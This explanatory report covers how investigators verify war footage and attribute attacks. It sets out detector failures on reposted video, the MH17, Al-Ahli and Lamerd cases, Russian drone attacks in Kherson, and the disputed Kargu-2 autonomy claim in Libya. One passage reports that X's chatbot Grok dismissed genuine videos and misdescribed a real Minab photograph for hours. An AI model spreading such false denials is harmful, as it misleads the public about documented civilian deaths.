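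A camera's sensor leaves a faint, fixed pattern in everything it records, because its pixels differ slightly in how strongly they respond to light. An examiner can estimate a phone's pattern by averaging many frames from it, then look for the same pattern in a disputed video. A match ties the video to that phone, but the test requires the phone (or other files from it) and a copy of the video close to the original recording. Compression tends to wipe out such faint signals. When Liu and colleagues compared the fine noise in a real frame and an AI-generated one, the two were nearly indistinguishable after 20 rounds of simulated reposting.

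Signed provenance data is a record of where a file came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media organizations that wrote it. The records themselves usually go by the name of content credentials. They work roughly like this:

1. A camera or app computes a hash of the picture and adds details such as the time and the device.
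2. It signs the package with a secret key.
3. Editing software that supports the standard adds a signed entry for what the editor changed.
4. Anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key. If somebody has altered the picture or the record without signing again, the check fails.

A valid camera signature is strong evidence that the camera produced the file, but it can't rule out a staged scene or a camera pointed at a screen playing a fake. A missing signature means very little, because few files carry one and reposting can strip it out. In *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026), of the human rights group WITNESS, call adoption of signed credentials limited and suggest that photo agencies start by requiring them. People who risk arrest for filming will need credentials that leave out their names.

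Watermarks such as SynthID can also provide evidence of AI use but can't rule it out. Detecting SynthID in a picture is good evidence that Google's AI produced or changed at least part of it, though the AI might have only sharpened a real photograph. If no watermark is found, any other company's generator could still have made the picture.

### How detectors perform on reposted video

Automated detectors score how likely a clip is to be synthetic. Many do very well on clean test videos, but footage of an attack has usually passed through several apps before an investigator sees it.

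Liu and colleagues tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos they had collected, about 70% of them AI-generated or AI-edited, including footage of war, crime and disasters. Before testing, they re-encoded each video between 1 and 20 times, using settings measured from real uploads to six platforms, including WhatsApp, TikTok and X. They set each detector to flag no more than 1% of the real videos. At that setting, the best detector, WaveRep, caught 14.1% of the fakes and the next best, Skyra-RL, caught 11.4%. None of the other 16 caught more than 4%, and random guessing would catch 1%.

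To find out why, the researchers ran some of the detectors on an older test set and on their own videos before and after the simulated reposting. The scores below are the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Older test set | New videos, before reposting | New videos, after five or more re-encodes |
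|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | 0.98 | 0.93 | about 0.5 |
| Skyra-RL | 0.74 | 0.63 | about 0.57 |
| D3 | about 0.69 | about 0.69 | about 0.69 |

WaveRep looks for fine pixel patterns that generators leave behind, but platforms discard those patterns when they compress files. Skyra-RL, built on a model that interprets images and language, lost more accuracy when the generators and subjects changed. D3 measures how the picture changes from frame to frame. Reposting barely affected it, but it was never very accurate.

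Some of the other errors are particularly bad for war footage. Phone videos of explosions normally have low-light noise, shifting focus and distortion from fast movement. D3's rate of wrongly flagging real videos was 39 percentage points higher for videos with such effects than for ordinary ones. Detectors that reason about what a scene depicts made the opposite mistake of passing fakes as real. One of them, Ivy-xDetector, caught only about a third as many fakes of war, crime, disaster or security footage as it did of other subjects, possibly because people expect such footage to look poor and chaotic.

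Liang and colleagues got similar results with a different design. They took 1,830 real clips of crises and had nine video generators make fakes from the first frame of each, probably much as the Evin forger did with the old photograph. Then they simulated reposting by converting the format, halving the resolution, cutting the frame rate to eight frames per second and adding a fake news badge. On average, five configurations of language models trained to detect AI video caught 46.0% of the fakes before these changes and 1.4% after them. Adding the badge to clips that had gone through only the format conversion cut the detection rate from 29.9% to 14.0%, even though the scene itself was unchanged.

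*Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) tested a detector that examines what is left of each frame after accounting for motion. The detector's score fell only from 0.85 to 0.84 under heavier compression. But in a test on 32 pairs of real and synthetic clips, cutting the frame rate to 10 frames per second lowered the score to 0.60. Reposted and screen-recorded clips can also lose frames, so the method needs larger tests before investigators rely on it.

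### Why a flag is weak evidence when most clips are real

Even a much better detector would mislead investigators who ignore how common fakes are. In a hypothetical archive of 1,000 clips, 100 are synthetic. A detector that catches 90% of the synthetic clips and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones would flag 135 clips, 45 of them real.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 90 | 10 | 100 |
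| Real | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A third of the 135 clips the detector flags, 45 in all, are real. An inquiry that deleted every flagged clip would lose these recordings, some of which might be the only record of a death. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 18, so by the odds rule it raises the odds that a clip is synthetic from 1:9 to 2:1.

The share of flagged clips that are real depends heavily on how many of the clips are synthetic. If half of the 1,000 clips were synthetic, the same detector would flag 475, and 25 of those, about 5%, would be real. If 10 were synthetic, about 85% of the flagged clips would be real. Nobody knows the true share of synthetic clips for a given war, and it surely differs between viral posts from anonymous accounts and files that a known witness hands over. An investigator should therefore ask where a clip came from before deciding how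 much weight to give a detector's score.

At its measured rates, WaveRep would catch about 14 of the 100 fakes in the same invented archive and wrongly flag 9 real clips, so about 39% of its flags would be wrong. A clip that it passed would still have a 9% chance of being synthetic, against 10% before the test, so a clean result from such a detector is almost no evidence that a video is real. The human reviewers in Liang and colleagues' study would be wrong even more often when they flagged a clip. At their error rates, more than three-quarters of the clips they called generated would be genuine.

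### When people dismiss genuine footage as fake

After the Minab school strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was real (Rigot and Alimardani, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*). A British member of parliament shared a different image, of a funeral for Iranian schoolchildren, that was AI-generated (Full Fact, 2026). Fakes like this make it easier to dismiss real photographs as AI-generated.

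Some denials come with imitation forensic evidence. On March 1, 2026, the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. An X user posted colored "heatmaps" of the pictures and concluded that they were very likely AI-generated. Two specialists whom anlen and Alimardani consulted found the heatmaps implausible, and one thought AI had produced the heatmaps themselves. Kouchari published his unedited photographs beside the edited versions, but he expected this to persuade nobody and later deleted the post. Better evidence already existed in pictures that a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had taken of the same scene seconds later from another position.

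Eight days after the Niloofar Square strike, an account with the name of a research institute challenged the authenticity of a New York Times photograph of a crowd in Tehran. It used error level analysis, which looks for parts of an image that have compressed differently from the rest. But the account had analyzed a screenshot of an Instagram post, so the result reflected the screenshot and not the photograph. The thread drew more than 600,000 views.

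People may also dismiss real videos that someone releases to disprove a rumor. After rumors that an Iranian strike had killed Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, he gave a press conference, and people claimed to see a sixth finger in the video, which was real. One post about the finger drew nearly five million views, according to *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026). BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found that users and X's chatbot, Grok, also dismissed each new video of him. The EBU reported that Grok had also spent hours wrongly describing a real picture from Minab as old. Chatbots like Grok are a poor substitute for checking a source.

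View counts measure how far a denial travels but not how many people it convinces. Anlen and Alimardani report that many in the Iranian diaspora had already accepted the claim about the New York Times photograph by the time the newspaper replied. Other evidence points to a wider loss of trust. Rigot and Alimardani write that in June 2025 some Iranians assumed their government was inventing civilian deaths until they saw the effects themselves, though decades of official lying had much to do with that. Researchers at University College Cork analyzed misinformation about deepfakes (realistic synthetic media) during the war in Ukraine and found that much of it consisted of people calling real media deepfakes, according to The Irish Times' *University College Cork study finds ‘deepfakes’ from Ukraine war undermining trust* (2023). The researchers also warned that campaigns to raise awareness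 of deepfakes may lower trust in genuine videos. Their study was not an experiment, so it can't show how much any one denial changed people's beliefs.

### Judges and jurors

Doubts about footage could do the most damage to accountability in court. The TRUE project at Swansea University studies how deepfakes affect trust in user-generated evidence, meaning recordings that ordinary people make on their own devices.

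In September 2023 the project staged and recorded a mock criminal trial, presided over by Howard Morrison, a former judge of the International Criminal Court. The central exhibit was a real airstrike video, verified by Bellingcat, that appeared to show a second strike landing while rescuers were pulling an injured person from the rubble. According to Swansea University, the defense argued that jurors could not rely on the video because nobody knew for certain who had filmed it, so that person could not testify. The defense could make this argument without proving that the video was fake. According to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Trust in Evidence in an Era of Deepfakes*, the researchers planned to show the recording to mock jurors and analyze their deliberations. These can show what worries jurors, such as the missing witness, the platform or the possibility of AI, which a verdict alone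 would not.

At the International Criminal Court, judges rather than jurors decide the facts. In *New Evidence, New Challenges*, McDermott Rees, Hausknecht and Liefgreen therefore examined those judges' views on such recordings and on judging in an age of AI.

In a California lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers suggested that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. Scholars use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty party gains from such doubts. The TRUE researchers wrote in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* that they had not yet seen the tactic in proceedings over mass atrocities, but expected that it might become popular. If prosecutors wait to verify footage until a defendant claims it is fake, they may find that the witness has moved and the original file is gone.

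### Which test should carry most weight

Investigators should give the most weight to a clip's origin and to independent evidence of the same event. Reposting erases the traces that detectors and sensor tests depend on, but it usually leaves details such as the tiles on a gate visible. Better generators will make fewer visible errors, but they won't change whether a second, unconnected photographer was in Niloofar Square.

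However, people can fake independent corroboration. Within half an hour of the Evin clip, other accounts in the same network were claiming to have heard the explosions. Investigators need to establish that their sources are separate people, preferably by contacting them.

The timing of a match also matters. Suppose a clip that appears ten minutes after a strike shows one corner of a building falling while the water tank on the roof stays upright. If a satellite image the next day shows exactly that damage, a forger would have had to guess it. If the clip appeared after the satellite image, the match is much weaker evidence that the clip is real, because a forger could have copied the damage from the image.

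Footage from a drone's own camera is harder to test. Usually nobody else filmed from that angle, and anyone can add a box and text to the footage to make it look as though a program had selected a target. Landmarks and damage can confirm where the drone flew and what it hit, but the on-screen markings need to be checked against the original recording or with someone who operated the drone.

Investigators should reject a clip as evidence of an attack when they have positive proof of fabrication, such as the older image it was made from or an impossible event that compression can't explain. They should still keep the file, because it may help show who tried to deceive the public. Rejecting the clip casts no doubt on the attack itself. Israel did bomb Evin Prison, and Iranian authorities said 80 people died.

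Many clips will have no known source, no second angle and no detail that a forger could not have guessed. Investigators should keep these clips and describe them as unverified, but no finding should depend on them. A detector's score shouldn't change that, whether it suggests the clip is real or fake, though if a clip is flagged as AI-generated, that is a good reason to look harder for its source. If the person who filmed a clip later comes forward with the phone, the clip may become usable.

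## Identifying the weapon and the side that fired it

A verified video can show that a missile hit a building without showing whose missile it was. Investigators have to identify the munition and then work out who could have fired it and who did. The second step is easier to get wrong, because a firm identification of the weapon can make it seem obvious who fired it. If software may have played a part, investigators also need this answer to know which side to ask for the engagement logs.

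### What a weapon leaves behind

The best evidence is usually a piece of the weapon. An explosion shreds the warhead's casing but often spares tail fins, motor nozzles and the small motors that move the fins. A part number on one of these pieces identifies a design that thousands of identical parts may share, and may be enough to name the type of missile. A serial number identifies a single item, so it may let the manufacturer say which customer received it. American parts often also carry a five-character code for the manufacturer.

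Where a weapon fragment was found matters almost as much as what it is, because people carry fragments off as souvenirs or pile them up for cameras. A fin filmed in the crater an hour after the blast is much better evidence than the same fin on a table in a police station a week later.

Damage can also narrow the list of possible weapons. A bomb that explodes after burying itself digs a deep crater, and a small rocket that explodes on contact leaves a shallow one. A warhead that bursts in the air may leave no crater, only small holes in walls and pavement. Lines drawn back through several of these holes should meet near where the warhead exploded. Craters are more useful for ruling weapons out than for choosing between similar ones. A crater one meter wide is hard to reconcile with a one-ton bomb, but several kinds of rocket and shell could have made it.

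Sound can also help identify a weapon. One that flies faster than sound reaches its target before its noise does, so a growing roar heard near the point of impact suggests a slower weapon. Someone off to one side may hear the flight and the impact in a different order, so investigators need to know where the microphone was.

If two cameras filmed a weapon in flight, investigators can plot its path and extend it backward to estimate the launch site. This works well for an unguided rocket, which follows a predictable curve once its motor stops. A guided missile can turn, so the extended path may lead to the wrong place.

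### From "only one party has it" to "that party fired it"

Investigators may attribute an attack to the only party in the war that owns the type of weapon used, but they can be wrong about the type or about who else could have fired it. Suppose they are 95% sure of the type, and 90% sure that nobody else could have fired a weapon of that type. The chance that both are right is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. The probability that this party fired the weapon is somewhat higher, because it might have fired a different type. Still, two steps that each look nearly certain can leave too much doubt for a criminal court.

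The argument that only one side has a particular weapon fails when armies capture weapons, copy them, buy them through third countries or inherit them from the same former state. In 2019, for example, UN experts looking into missile strikes near Tripoli, Libya, identified a Chinese-made Blue Arrow air-launched missile from photographs of the debris, according to Lee in *Chinese-made missiles and drones used in Libya conflict, UN experts find*. The experts thought it "almost certain" that neither China nor the manufacturer had supplied it to Libya directly, so identifying the manufacturer did not establish who had supplied the missile or who had fired it. The panel asked China for information about suppliers and also looked into Chinese-made drones and a possible role for the United Arab Emirates in the campaign of Khalifa Haftar, the commander trying to take the capital.

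When the type of weapon does not show which side fired it, investigators look for other evidence. They can check who had launchers within range of the target. They can also look for photographs of the launcher, the unit's orders and logbooks, and intercepted calls between its members. The investigation of Flight MH17 had to use most of these methods for this reason.

### Flight MH17

On July 17, 2014, a missile destroyed a Malaysia Airlines passenger jet over eastern Ukraine, where government forces were fighting separatists backed by Russia. All 298 people on board died.

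The Dutch Safety Board, which investigates accidents without assigning blame, identified the weapon in 2015. Some fragments from the cockpit and the crew's bodies were shaped like bow ties, which pointed to one model of warhead for the Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile. The cockpit voice recorder had also captured a 2.3-millisecond peak of sound at the end of the recording. Four microphones picked it up at slightly different moments, and the board used these differences to place the explosion outside the aircraft, above and to the left of the cockpit. By calculating the missile's path, it narrowed the possible launch area to about 320 square kilometers.

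Both Ukraine and Russia had Buks, so investigators had to trace the launcher. Local people photographed and filmed a Buk on a truck passing through separatist-held towns that day. Footage from the next morning showed a launcher that seemed to be missing one missile. Bellingcat compared dents and faded markings on the launcher with videos Russians posted of a military convoy weeks earlier, and matched it to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. The Joint Investigation Team, a group of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine, announced the same match in 2018. It also had intercepted phone calls, including one from the morning of the attack in which separatists discussed where to put a Buk that had arrived with its crew.

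Russia's defense ministry used serial numbers on recovered missile parts to blame Ukraine for the attack. In 2018 it presented records that it said showed the factory had sent that missile to a unit in western Ukraine in 1986. Even if the records were genuine, they would show who received the missile 28 years before the attack, not who held it on the day. Tracing a weapon to its holder by serial number also requires records of where it went after delivery.

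In November 2022 the District Court of The Hague accepted that a Buk missile fired from a farm field near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory, had brought down Flight MH17, and that the launcher had come from Russia. In their absence, it convicted two Russians, Igor Girkin and Sergey Dubinskiy, and a Ukrainian, Leonid Kharchenko, of murder and of causing the crash, and sentenced them to life in prison. Under Dutch law, the evidence must both meet legal minimums and convince the judges.

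The court could not establish who had fired the missile or why. It thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but this was no defence for the three men found guilty, because they had no legal right to shoot down military aircraft either. It convicted them for their parts in obtaining, moving and using the launcher. It acquitted a fourth man, Oleg Pulatov, for lack of proof that he had contributed enough to the launch. The evidence located the launcher to within one field but did not show what each man in the chain had done. Russia's own responsibility was a matter for other bodies, including the European Court of Human Rights.

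### Al-Ahli hospital

On the evening of October 17, 2023, an explosion killed people sheltering in the grounds of Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City. Palestinian officials blamed an Israeli airstrike and said 471 people had died. Israel blamed a rocket that had failed in flight after Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group, fired it toward Israel. US intelligence agencies estimated that 100 to 300 people had died.

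Much of the early argument was about a clip from an Al Jazeera broadcast in which a light climbs over Gaza, flares and vanishes shortly before the explosion at the hospital. US intelligence analysts judged that it showed a rocket whose motor had failed. A visual investigation by The New York Times traced the object to a launch site in Israel and concluded that it had exploded miles from the hospital. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, concluded that it was an Israeli interceptor missile. The group also argued that the Palestinian rockets visible that evening had burned all their fuel in flight, which would weaken Israel's explanation for the large fireball.

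If the object was an interceptor, the clip is not evidence of a failed rocket. It isn't evidence of an Israeli strike either, because the video may not show whatever hit the car park.

Human Rights Watch reported in November 2023 that the sound before the explosion, the fireball, the small crater and the pattern of fragments were all consistent with a rocket of the kind Palestinian groups commonly use. It considered a large air-dropped bomb highly unlikely. Forensic Architecture had interpreted the marks around the crater as a sign that the weapon came from the northeast, the direction of Israel, while other analysts thought they showed it came from the opposite direction. The images of these scratches in the asphalt are low-quality and allow both interpretations.

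The organizations were also answering slightly different questions. Forensic Architecture's strongest work tested Israel's account of one video. Human Rights Watch asked what type of weapon best fitted the damage and said that only a fuller investigation could determine who fired it. US agencies stated high confidence that Israel was not responsible but low confidence that Islamic Jihad was. Israel had released an intercepted call in which two men seemed to blame Islamic Jihad, but the agencies could not confirm who the speakers were. Earshot, an audio investigation group, found signs that somebody had combined two separate recordings to make the call.

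Rockets usually leave pieces such as a motor tube or tail fin. One of these, photographed where it fell and examined by a laboratory that both sides trusted, would probably have settled the type of weapon, but Hamas controlled the site and no independent team collected any. If Israel had released its raw radar tracks of that evening's launches, they could have shown whether a rocket came down on the hospital. Each side withheld or failed to preserve evidence that could have tested its own account, and further analysis of the same clips was unlikely to make up for that.

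### The Lamerd sports hall

Lamerd, a town in southern Iran, came under attack on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. A resident read the times of the explosions off security cameras, according to an Iranian reporter cited by Airwars, a London nonprofit that tracks civilian harm. The explosions came at 17:37:46 and 17:37:56 in two neighborhoods, and at 17:38:17 at the sports hall. Another Iranian report gave the number of missiles as four.

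Thomas, Sardarizadeh and Jalali (2026), reporting for BBC Verify, showed several experts pictures of debris and warped metal from a street in Lamerd, and none could say what it was. The identification came from video and damage instead. The New York Times (2026) verified footage of a missile exploding in midair over homes about 900 feet from the hall. The missile's silhouette matched the Precision Strike Missile (PrSM), a new American ballistic missile that bursts above its target and throws out small tungsten pellets. Photographs showed holes all over the walls at both places.

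US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, rejected the finding. CENTCOM (2026) stated that US forces had not struck within 30 miles of Lamerd that day. It also argued that a PrSM is 13 feet long and that the missile in the video looked twice that length, like an Iranian Hoveyzeh cruise missile.

Six experts who spoke independently to the BBC disagreed that the weapon was a Hoveyzeh. The Hoveyzeh has wings at the middle of its body and a jet engine underneath. Amael Kotlarski of Janes, a defense intelligence company, said both would be visible from any angle. Trevor Ball of Bellingcat thought the engine's visibility would depend on the angle, but that the silhouette and length fitted a PrSM much better. The experts also knew of no Hoveyzeh that explodes in midair, though Kotlarski conceded that there was little solid data on its warhead.

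The camera may explain the dispute over the missile's length. A fast object moves while the shutter is open and leaves a streak longer than itself. If we assume that the missile was traveling at 1,000 meters a second and that the security camera's shutter stayed open for 1/250 of a second, the missile moved 4 meters during the exposure.

1,000 m/s × 1/250 s = 4 m

Blur would have made a PrSM, which is about 4 meters long, look about 8 meters long in a side view. It would also have smeared the small fins near the nose that one expert recognized, so an investigator who attributes the extra length to blur can't take the fins at face value. The original file and the camera's settings would show how much blur there was.

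An analyst at McKenzie Intelligence, another firm the BBC consulted, said that one Iranian missile might malfunction over the town, but that several were unlikely to do so at the same time and place. This argument is strong against separate faults but weaker against a shared one, such as a crew entering the same wrong coordinates into every missile. Wrong coordinates would not explain the midair bursts or the pellet holes, however, whereas a PrSM explains all of these.

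The evidence for the sports hall is weaker than for the homes. The security video from across the street shows an explosion just above the building, but no missile. Investigators connect the hall to the PrSM through the similar burst, the similar holes and the timing. In April 2026, The New York Times added evidence that PrSMs had hit the hall, the school beside it and two residential areas. One of the dead was Helma Ahmadizadeh, a 10-year-old at volleyball practice, who told her coach that she felt something had entered her body. The New York Times (2026) reported that doctors found a small object embedded in her. If the hospital kept it, a laboratory could test whether it is tungsten, which might give investigators the fragment the case lacks. They would also need to document the object's chain of custody.

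The evidence linking the missile to the United States is unusually strong. Associated Press' *New US missile appears to have left wide path of death* (2026) reports that Central Command posted a picture the day after the attack that experts identified as a PrSM launch. Three days later it announced that it had used the missile in combat for the first time, in Iran, without saying where. Israel's military denied striking that far south that day, and experts knew of no Israeli missile that bursts in midair. Thomas and colleagues noticed that a Pentagon map of strikes in the first 100 hours marked the area around Lamerd. The map was only illustrative and covered four days, so it can't place a strike in the town on February 28, but it fits poorly with the denial.

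Six weapons experts told the Associated Press that they believed PrSMs had hit Lamerd. Their assessments and those of the BBC's six experts are not twelve independent findings, because the experts worked from much the same footage and some may have spoken to both outlets.

Airwars mapped where the missiles burst, where people had reportedly died and where holes appeared, then measured how far the deaths and holes were from the bursts. Civilians died up to 50 meters away, and the damage reached more than three times as far. Associated Press repeated the measurement for the deaths using Iranian media reports and videos. The pattern fits a weapon designed to scatter tens of thousands of pellets, but Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, has not published a radius for comparison.

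A Revolutionary Guard compound stands next to the hall and may have been the target, but it appeared undamaged in a satellite image from March 9. Nobody outside the military has explained why three accurate missiles would all miss it. They may have been aimed at something else, or somebody may have supplied the wrong coordinates. Investigators can't tell which from the wreckage.

Accounts of who died and where also conflict. An Iranian news agency named 21 victims, and The New York Times confirmed their deaths using photographs of coffins, recordings of funeral speeches and social media. Iran's Permanent Representative to the UN (2026) wrote that more than 18 female athletes had died in the hall. The Times found two girls from the volleyball practice among the dead, and most of the other victims appeared to have died in the residential areas. Iran could be right about the missile and wrong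 about who died where, so investigators have to check the two claims separately.

In September 2026 the UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the Lamerd strike, and that it was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The mission counted 22 civilians killed, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The activist site YAC News reports in *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) that the mission interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, videos and munitions analysis for the report, which also covers the Tomahawk strike on Minab and Iran's crackdown on protesters. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, citing what it called the UN Human Rights Council's bias. Central Command has maintained its denial, which it says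 is based on an earlier review.

Based on the public evidence, a PrSM is by far the best explanation. A record of where every PrSM fired that day went could overturn that conclusion, but only the US military has one.

### Drone crews who film their own attacks in Kherson

In the Ukrainian city of Kherson, the type of weapon is almost no help in identifying which side carried out an attack, because Russian and Ukrainian soldiers fly the same kinds of small commercial drone and use them to drop grenades or crash into targets.

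But the drones carry cameras, and Russian drone crews and channels close to them posted the footage on the messaging app Telegram. In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian forces had killed nearly 150 civilians in short-range drone attacks since July 2024 along more than 100 kilometers of the Dnipro's western bank. It concluded that the killings amounted to crimes against humanity and war crimes. An October 2025 report extended the findings to about 300 kilometers.

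The commission examined hundreds of these videos and compared them with interviews and other records. An investigator can do this roughly as follows:

1. Geolocate the street from the drone's footage and find the victims or witnesses, who can confirm the date and what they were doing.
2. Look for a unit's emblem or name on the video, and find the channel that posted it first.
3. Check whether that unit was stationed within range. Russian forces held the opposite bank of the river, and small drones have a short reach.
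4. See whether the same channel posted footage of other attacks, which can show a pattern as well as a single act.

The videos are also evidence of what the crews knew, because they show roughly what the pilot saw. An investigator can only estimate that from a crater. In many of the videos, the pilot watches a pedestrian, a cyclist or a car for some time before attacking. Some of the channels told residents to leave or face attack.

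Linking the channel that posted the footage to a military unit is the weakest part of the identification. Supporters run some channels, and channels repost one another's footage or add their own logos to it. A unit may also claim a strike that a neighboring unit carried out. Investigators can look for an earlier copy without the logo, compare the on-screen display with other footage from the unit, or question captured pilots. Even a firm link to a unit doesn't establish who was at the controls, though voices, call signs and duty rosters may help.

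Crews post the strikes they are proud of, so their videos can't show how many attacks failed or how many victims nobody filmed. The videos also overrepresent attacks that a person watched on a screen, and an autonomous drone may transmit no video. In that case, investigators would have to look inside the drone for signs of autonomy.

### How strong each finding is

| Case | Decisive evidence | Weakest link | Confidence stated |
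|---|---|---|---|
| MH17, 2014 | Bow-tie fragments, images of one launcher, intercepted calls | Who fired the missile, and why | Criminal convictions of three men; one acquittal |
| Tripoli, 2019 | Photographs of missile debris | Who supplied the missile and who fired it | "Almost certain" only that China did not supply it directly |
| Al-Ahli, 2023 | Small crater and pattern of damage | No recovered fragment; disputed video and intercept | US agencies: high confidence that it was not Israel, low confidence that it was Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch: apparently a rocket, with the shooter undetermined |
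| Lamerd, 2026 | Missile's silhouette, midair bursts, pellet holes, and US statements about using PrSMs in Iran | No identified fragment; no missile visible in the sports hall video | UN mission: reasonable grounds to believe. The United States denies the strike |
| Kherson, 2024–2025 | Videos from the attacking drones, matched to places and witnesses | Whether the channel that posted a video belongs to the unit that filmed it | UN commission: crimes against humanity and war crimes, on reasonable grounds |

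## Telling whether a weapon chose its own target

The Russian crews in Kherson filmed themselves picking out pedestrians. Most attacks leave no such recording, so investigators must use other evidence to determine whether a person or the weapon selected the target. The best-known claim that a weapon selected its own target comes from Libya, but the evidence for it is much weaker than its fame suggests.

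### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In spring 2020, Turkey was helping Libya's UN-recognized government push Khalifa Haftar's forces away from Tripoli. It supplied the Kargu-2, a four-rotor loitering munition made by the Turkish state company STM. A soldier can fly it manually, or, according to STM, its software can recognize and attack vehicles and people.

Paragraph 63 of the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) states that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by remotely piloted combat aircraft "or" by "lethal autonomous weapons systems", a group in which it includes the Kargu-2 along with similar drones. It adds that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

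Neither statement shows who chose a target. Because of the word "or", the paragraph doesn't identify which kind of drone hit any particular convoy. A drone that doesn't need a radio link may still have had one, with an operator watching the video feed and marking targets.

The panel gave little evidence for the passage. A footnote covering the whole discussion of the fighting lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two think tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary, but doesn't link any of them to the Kargu-2. The annex on the drone is a single infographic. In its list of embargo violations, the panel dated its identification of the Kargu-2 to May 27, 2020. The government had announced its offensive on March 27, and many news reports placed the attack in March, but the panel gave no date for it.

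It also named no place, victim or operator, and did not explain how it knew which mode the drones were in. Nor did it state that anyone had died. A phrase about "significant casualties" in the next paragraph refers to Haftar's anti-aircraft systems, although a Verge article took it to mean his troops. (Rešlová, in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the Red Cross website, reprints both texts, so readers can compare them.)

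The panel's job of monitoring an arms embargo probably explains much of this. Turkey had broken the embargo by sending the drone, whatever mode it flew in. Turkey also gave the panel no detailed answers about its arms supplies.

Turkey denied the claim after the press picked it up. Ismail Demir, who ran the government's defense industry agency, said that Turkey could field such a capability but that its forces never engaged a target they had not fully identified. He added that people also controlled the drone's flight to the target, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'*, unnamed Turkish military sources confirmed that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times, but said that the drones had traveled to the target area on their own before operators decided whether to strike. Both accounts say that people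 chose the targets, but they disagree about whether people controlled the flight, and a recording from one control station could have tested both.

Experts disagreed about how much to infer from the passage. Zachary Kallenborn, whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* helped publicize it, told reporters that the panel "heavily implies, but does not state" that a drone had harmed someone while acting autonomously, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021). In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), he said, "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people". Jack McDonald of King's College London, who was more skeptical, pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles had hit the same troops, which makes it hard to attribute any casualty to one system.

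Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations raised a different objection, that loitering munitions with a good deal of autonomy were not new. Israel's Harpy, designed in the 1980s, circles an area and dives on any radar it detects. The UNIDIR commentary went further and counted programming the mission as a form of human control. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "autonomous" means, which even a complete flight log would not settle.

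### How the claim hardened

Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* opened by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers in Libya, and it left out the word "remotely" when it quoted the panel. CNET, in a passage carried by Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, quoted the same sentence but cut the remotely piloted aircraft and the "or", leaving only the autonomous weapons. A columnist in The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* attributed to the panel the claim that the drones were in "autonomous mode" and attacked without further human intervention, but paragraph 63 contains neither phrase.

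Some writers hedged with phrases such as "if confirmed", and NPR's account, carried by WRVO (2021), mentioned that the panel had not explicitly reported a death. But the hedges were mostly about whether anyone had died, and writers had come to assume that the autonomous attack itself had happened.

The panel used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" as the name of a type of weapon, and a Kargu-2 belongs to that type even when a soldier is flying it by hand. But a reader who learns that an autonomous weapon attacked soldiers will naturally assume that it did so autonomously. STM's advertising made that assumption easier. The UN's name on the cover gave it authority, though a panel of independent experts wrote the report and the UN declined to comment. Every article also relied on the same two sentences in the report.

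### What investigators can learn from a wreck

Arms treaty inspectors usually look at production, because nuclear weapons require equipment that is hard to hide. This works badly for autonomy, since one factory can build the same drone with or without it. Kallenborn therefore proposes verifying autonomy after drones have been used, by collecting those that fall, taking them apart, and combining the results with sensor data, intercepted messages and public records. Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones, so inspectors would have many to collect. The idea comes out of drone forensics, which *Sherlock Drone*, a RUSI Journal article by Kallenborn and Plichta, presents as an emerging method for militaries, police and international security.

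Investigators can begin by checking whether the drone's radio could receive commands. Kallenborn would treat a drone that could not receive them as strong evidence of autonomy, though investigators would first have to rule out the other explanations from the burnt-wreck example. A working receiver does not prove that a person chose the target. The crew may have needed it only for takeoff or to call off an attack, and may have lost contact long before the drone struck.

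Kallenborn argues that the presence of an AI chip is not conclusive, but that its absence would be strong evidence against autonomy. The chip may have been used only for terminal guidance, or for navigation by matching the ground to stored pictures. The argument about absence holds for a weapon that must recognize a truck in live video, which takes a lot of computing, but not for a Harpy, which only needs to detect a radar signal.

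Recovered software is worth far more than either. The examiner should copy the storage before anyone powers up the drone, because starting it can overwrite files, and then work on the copy. Several specific questions matter:

- Which objects did the developers train the recognition program to find?
- When the program finds one, does it draw a box on an operator's screen or steer toward the object?
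- Does the code wait for a person's approval at any point before the dive?
- Which mode was the drone in on its last flight?

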